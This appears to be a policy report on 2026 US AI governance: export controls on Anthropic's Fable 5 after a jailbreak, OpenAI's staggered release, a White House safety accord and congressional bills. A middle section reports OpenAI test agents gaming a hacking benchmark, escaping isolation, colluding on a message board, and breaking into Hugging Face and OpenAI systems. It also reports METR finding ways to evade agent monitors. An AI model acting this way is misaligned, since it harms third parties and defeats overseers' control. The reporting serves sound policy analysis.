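### How a rule about foreigners closed the service to everyone

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The order would have covered a customer in Paris, a French student visiting Boston and a French engineer at Anthropic's headquarters.

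Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an internet address shows at most their rough location. Because the order took effect immediately, the company switched the models off for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the model off the market for everybody. This is plausible, since officials say they had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model if the company could not fix the problem.

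Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes an immediate licence requirement on a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but never this broadly. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The order applied well beyond those countries, including to Canadians and Britons.

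It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

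Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access is nearly as good as having a copy. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover its source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a different argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be covered. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. But Lutnick restricted the whole models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with weapons. Commerce would have a much better case for controlling the weights, although a rule limited to them would not have affected ordinary customers.

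Critics also questioned the procedure. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the company much less reason to pursue the case.

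### How serious the jailbreak was

Lutnick's letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence but gave no technical details. Most of the government's public case came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could address the jailbreak by improving its filters, but it could do little about the government's systems except wait.

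Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

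Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. A jailbreak doesn't help an attacker if it unlocks only what other models already provide. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, but the government offered little to rebut it. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the office that does such work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the letter were strong.

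The government could have made a better argument by pointing out that a gap found within days of launch is evidence about the filters as a whole, and that a state agency might find a wider gap than Amazon did. Axios noted that less than three months before the launch, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. But this argument applies to every model that relies on filters, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

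### What Anthropic changed and promised

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. By the company's figures it stops that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts more ordinary programming work. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government:

- early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before general release;
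- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and participation in the clearinghouse for software flaws;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick described the deal slightly differently. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The executive order had left release decisions to the companies, but Anthropic was now promising to involve officials in them, including for future models, while its best product was off the market. Neither statement explains what happens if the two sides disagree. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the conditions as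 "the price of getting back online".

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first two. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had no common standard for judging what Amazon had found. But the first score has the same weakness as a moving baseline for biological uplift, because a serious jailbreak will look minor as widely available models improve.

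### GPT-5.6 goes first to approved customers

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

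OpenAI began the limited release the next day with about 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company gave officials the customers' names and received feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI rated the most capable version below its own "Critical" threshold for hacking (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In tests on two browsers, the model found flaws and parts of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

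CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) again said the delay followed a government request.

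### The earlier dispute with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the June order was punishment. Early in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. After Lutnick's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company.

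The treatment of a similar OpenAI product added to the suspicion. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, slightly more than Mythos Preview had in April. The model met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). It is a poor comparison with Fable 5, because OpenAI had aimed it at security companies and researchers, while anyone could buy Fable 5. Mythos 5 is a closer match, since Anthropic had also limited it to defenders, but the order still covered it.

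Other evidence suggests that officials were mainly worried about the technology. Two weeks later, they asked OpenAI to accept limits too, although they had no such quarrel with that company. Relations with Anthropic had also been improving. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was working in the spring on guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation. Sacks said the administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable 5 back on general sale "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

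The cases are also hard to compare because OpenAI agreed when officials asked, whereas Anthropic, according to the officials, had refused. Officials may have been tougher on Anthropic for that reason, out of hostility, or both. An order with published reasons and a standard that applied to every developer would have made their motive clearer.

### Partner lists and British testers

The government stayed involved after both models were on general sale. In mid-July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government to approve the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report and a White House official's reply that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

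In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

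A government has some reason to want to repair its own systems first. But AISI is one of the few public bodies able to test these models well, and it helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If British testers have to wait, they have less time to find a problem that the Americans missed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request.

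### Whether this amounts to licensing

The government's actions since June only partly fit the strict definition of licensing, under which the law bars a developer from releasing a model without government approval.

| Model | What the administration did | Legally binding? | Effect on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for any foreign user, three days after launch | Yes | Off the market from 12 June to 1 July |
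| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same requirement, then exempted listed organisations | Yes | None planned |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with approved customers | No | Delayed by 13 days |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, September | Asked the companies to keep them from British testers until US tests were complete | No | None reported |

For 18 days, Commerce explicitly required Anthropic to get a licence before offering Fable 5 to foreigners. The June executive order rules out using its own voluntary review as a licensing requirement, but Commerce relied on other laws. The White House can still say with some justification that no American law requires a developer to seek permission, given that clause and the many models released without any known government objection.

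The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against the administration. The left-leaning think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In its view, OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or delay a company while its rival went ahead. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, also calls the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Democratic representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who got access to new models with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

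It is hard to know how much fear influenced OpenAI's decision. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Kessler has since made the threat explicit. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

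The case for letting the executive act this quickly is reasonable. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that officials who suspect a serious jailbreak should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. If testers found that anyone could get a public model to hack at an expert level, a rule that took months of public comment would arrive far too late. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, though it would add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

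The main disagreement is about what has to follow an emergency order. In June there was no deadline for publishing the evidence and no fixed test that Anthropic had to pass. The order also did harm, because the defenders using Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks along with everyone else. If officials had been able to suspend a model for, say, ten days before having to justify the suspension to a judge, they could have acted just as fast on 12 June, and the power would have been much harder to abuse.

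"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what OpenAI and Anthropic experienced that summer, but the system was less thorough than actual licensing. A licensing agency would examine every covered model before release, whereas the administration acted on Fable 5 only because another company reported a problem. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the administration's August review process also applies only to closed models. It therefore leaves out open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once their weights are published.

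### The position in December 2026

Anthropic has put two more versions of Fable on general sale since the controls ended. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September while keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the next version as available to individuals and businesses. The voluntary review is in place, but the White House has not published the rules for it. Congress has neither confirmed nor removed the power that Commerce claimed in June. A developer whose model alarms officials can therefore expect a request to hold it back and, if it refuses, perhaps a letter like the one Anthropic received. There is no published threshold for the test results that would lead to either.

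## The OpenAI agents' break-in and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. The main model had never been on sale, so restrictions like those placed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier would not have prevented the attack. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, and California responded with a lawsuit.

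### What the agents did

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for solutions on outside services. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

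The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale that week, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

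The agents apparently wanted better test scores. Most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

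The tasks included 198, or 22 per cent of the total, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky methods instead. Other agents refused to take part, and Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The break-in looks more like cheating that got out of hand than an attempt to escape human control, though Hugging Face faced the same cleanup whatever the motive.

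OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the intrusion the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Other companies' models have also escaped from tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

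### Why rules on release did not apply

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards because a test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack. It later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems during this test more than a hundredfold. The research model was therefore probably more dangerous inside the company than it would have been in a product sold to customers.

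Most government rules take effect at or near release. The June executive order offers a review before a model goes to outside partners, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic restricted who could use two finished models. The EU's AI Act has an exemption for testing, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. Even SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have let developers keep testing a model too dangerous to release, although it would have required a way to shut the model down. SB 53 gives the state summaries of the risks from internal use but no power to order a change.

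Capability thresholds have a similar gap. They trigger safeguards once a test shows that a model is dangerous, but this break-in happened during the test. OpenAI's framework does require safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" hacking ability, and Platformer reported that AI safety experts thought the break-in showed the company's models had reached that level. But a developer cannot be sure of a new model's level before testing it. A safer rule would be to assume that an untested model is dangerous, as laboratories do with an unidentified virus. Testers could still switch off the model's refusals and filters if containment and monitoring were strong enough for the worst plausible result.

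### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Some of this work was resuming by late August, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also isolated its tests more strictly and moved staff to security and safety work. It said the changes had delayed its research at significant cost.

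Using its existing monitors more widely was one of OpenAI's simplest changes and may have been the most useful. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could have required this without anyone having to decide how dangerous the model was.

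Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and METR took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. But the agreed scope of the investigation excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May and the attack on OpenAI's network after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

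A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation objected that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, required by law if companies would not offer it. In July, METR had made the milder request that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The commenter has the stronger case on scope, because METR and Redwood could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the terms stopped them from assessing whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

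In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had in July for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that the system did not cover reinforcement learning when they began. OpenAI had said in August that it was already monitoring many of its leading training runs before the break-in. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different systems, and outsiders would not have known to ask about the discrepancy if OpenAI had not given METR access.

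### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Most other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

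1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

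The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Because the first commitment covers training, the accord addresses the danger inside the company, which the June order left out.

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Some reports list his company as xAI, which makes the models, and others as SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, explain that xAI is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX is therefore the better name for the signatory, and the White House has used it since.

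Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. It is not clear why. Both companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they do not object to safety commitments in general. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then wrote most of the accord. Zuckerberg's role was first reported by Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

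Meta's choice is easy to understand, because the accord has no equivalent of the Code's risk tiers or its duty to hold back models with unacceptable risk, and no regulator can impose fines under it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

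Many of the measures were not new either. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of them or had previously promised to. OpenAI, for example, already had a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2026) said in July was overseeing its review of the break-in. The committee had not prevented the attack. But a good internal team of the kind the accord describes might have noticed in May that agents were getting online, or that the monitors were not running on the hacking tests.

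Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. By December the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was discussing with the companies how to carry it out.

### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own account gives the state evidence, particularly the warning signs in May and the monitors that were not running. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack. OpenAI can respond that it had tested the containment and that the agents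 got out through previously unknown software flaws.

The complaint relies on older laws, perhaps because no report suggests that the break-in caused harm close to what SB 53 counts as catastrophic. But a class action filed by private plaintiffs in San Francisco cites SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. The suit alleges that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law.

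If courts accept that argument, developers will have a strong reason to contain their tests, even if no legislature acts. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market launch that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts can order changes and award money, and the accord provides for neither. But courts are slow, and developers may not be able to learn from a ruling about one break-in how much containment is enough for the next model.

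The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also began investigating that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. After signing the accord, Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI and did not include the FTC.

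The FTC needed no new law to open its inquiry, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could also give the accord some legal force, since a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor might be deceiving its customers. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague promise. The inquiry is also poorly suited to a danger inside a laboratory, since the first victim was another company and not a customer. Still, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

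### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. It "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

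The dates show whether a company is late, but there is no penalty for lateness. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no date by which an auditor must finish. The accord does not define an adequate audit either. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, ask it one narrow question, wait a year for the answer and still meet its commitment.

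Financial audits work better partly because the law says which companies need them and auditors follow published standards. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the AI auditors. Her company stands to gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. Two weeks before Trump signed the accord, Stavros Gadinis argued that AI companies needed independent standards and audits more than a regulator controlled by the White House (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The accord provides for the audits but leaves the companies to develop the standards.

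An Illinois law already addresses some of these gaps, with rules on the auditor's independence, access to documents and the publication of the report. But the Illinois audits start in January 2028, a year after the companies are due to hire auditors under the accord.

### Evaluators already working inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators in before they agreed to the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations.

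| | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Evaluators at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three researchers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six days on site; about 1,300 records, mostly from one week | Similar to an employee's | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| Publication | Own report, with some redactions | Own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them | Own reports; OpenAI can ask for delays |
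| What the company can remove | Redactions noted where they mattered to the conclusions | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger than those OpenAI offers its evaluators. With an employee's access, an evaluator can follow up something unexpected, such as a forgotten warning from May, without having to negotiate for the documents. OpenAI could also use its right to redact confidential information to withhold a lot, and a delay could hold back a finding until after a launch. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so scrutiny under its generous terms depends on METR alone. OpenAI's four evaluators may notice different problems, and at least one may be willing to criticise the company when the others are not.

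Both arrangements are weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote the terms with them, and no law stops either company from ending the arrangement. The evaluators have little power except to publish. Publishing is still useful, as METR's October findings showed, and OpenAI now says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

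It is also unclear whether these evaluators will count as the auditors the accord requires. If they do, Anthropic and OpenAI may have met that deadline months early. The other four signatories might instead hire a commercial firm that checks paperwork and reports only to the board. That could also satisfy the accord's audit requirement, but it would tell the public much less.

### Faster than a law, or instead of one

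Voluntary terms are quicker than legislation. Trump and the companies signed the accord 70 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, with the first deadlines set for 93 days later. New York's frontier AI law will take effect more than a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. The parties can also revise an accord as companies learn more, which matters because nobody has settled how to contain thousands of cooperating agents. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

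But the government has faster tools than an accord. In June the Commerce Department used an export rule to take Fable 5 off the market within hours. Its authority to do so was doubtful, and an export rule is a clumsy way to make a laboratory monitor its tests, but the action shows that the administration will act quickly and with legal force when it chooses to. OpenAI had also made its most important changes before the accord. The accord mainly got five other companies to promise similar oversight, which matters most for the companies that had the least oversight in place.

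Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Supporters can answer that the accord does not rule out any of these. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

The politicians involved gave less reason to expect that. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said companies should police themselves. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Members of Congress have proposed bills since the break-in, so the accord has not ended calls for a law. But it makes it easy for opponents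 to reply that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

The strength of that reply will depend largely on what the auditors publish. If they release detailed findings in 2027, legislators will have better evidence than Newsom had when he vetoed SB 1047, and a tested set of practices to copy. If the companies only announce that they have hired auditors, Congress will have lost time and learned very little. The accord would have been much more useful as a temporary measure if it had required the auditors to publish by a fixed date. The White House got six rival companies to sign, so it could probably have got them to agree to that too.

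## Three bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, the day after the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and all three will have to start again when a new Congress begins in January.

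### Who tests a model, and who decides

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a House draft six months earlier would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a developer has to wait for an answer.

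| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised in November after the first version stalled | Introduced on 3 December | Draft text published on 2 December |
| Republican sponsors | None on the revised version | None | One |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
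| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block it | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue an emergency order |
| Use inside the company | Large developers report catastrophic risks (July version) | Approval rule concerns release | Government tests the model first |
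| Limits on the speed of development | None | None | Regulator can require them |

FRONTIER requires the least of developers because it has no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version would have made every frontier developer publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the day of release, much as California does. Its penalties were stronger than California's, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

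The July version also required the Commerce Department to license the organisations that check the developers' work. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom endorsed the bill, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could keep up. Competition could also reward the most lenient verifiers, as it did among the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008. Licensing would help prevent this only if the department was willing to revoke licences.

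MONITOR uses the same kind of verifier but adds true licensing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also apply to developers that officials currently overlook or favour. However, licensing would delay harmless models, and the delay could be long if the regulator has as little money as CAISI has now.

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would have to accept them, whereas Anthropic chose to host METR's staff. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit over that attack has had to rely on older laws.

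### SAFE's limits on speed

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Under the provision Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

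Suppose a company's best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 10 hours, and that this figure doubles every four months. After a year, the company's best model could handle 80-hour tasks. If the regulator allowed only one doubling a year, the best model would reach 20 hours after one year and 80 after three. Defenders would gain two years, far more than the roughly five months Project Glasswing gave them.

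The limit would be hard to apply because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and so might break the limit unknowingly. A limit on computing power would avoid that problem but would share the weaknesses of compute thresholds. The oversight requirement looks easier to enforce, since an inspector can at least check whether people approve each experiment.

A limit on American companies would not slow foreign developers such as Z.ai, whose models were only four to seven months behind on hacking this year. If a rival abroad kept doubling every four months and published the weights, most of the gain in the example would disappear. The power would therefore be most useful as part of an agreement with other countries, or against a dangerous capability that foreign developers were not close to reaching.

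### The 18-month delay

The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, and recent history supports them. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's newest model, and Claude Mythos Preview was still ten months away.

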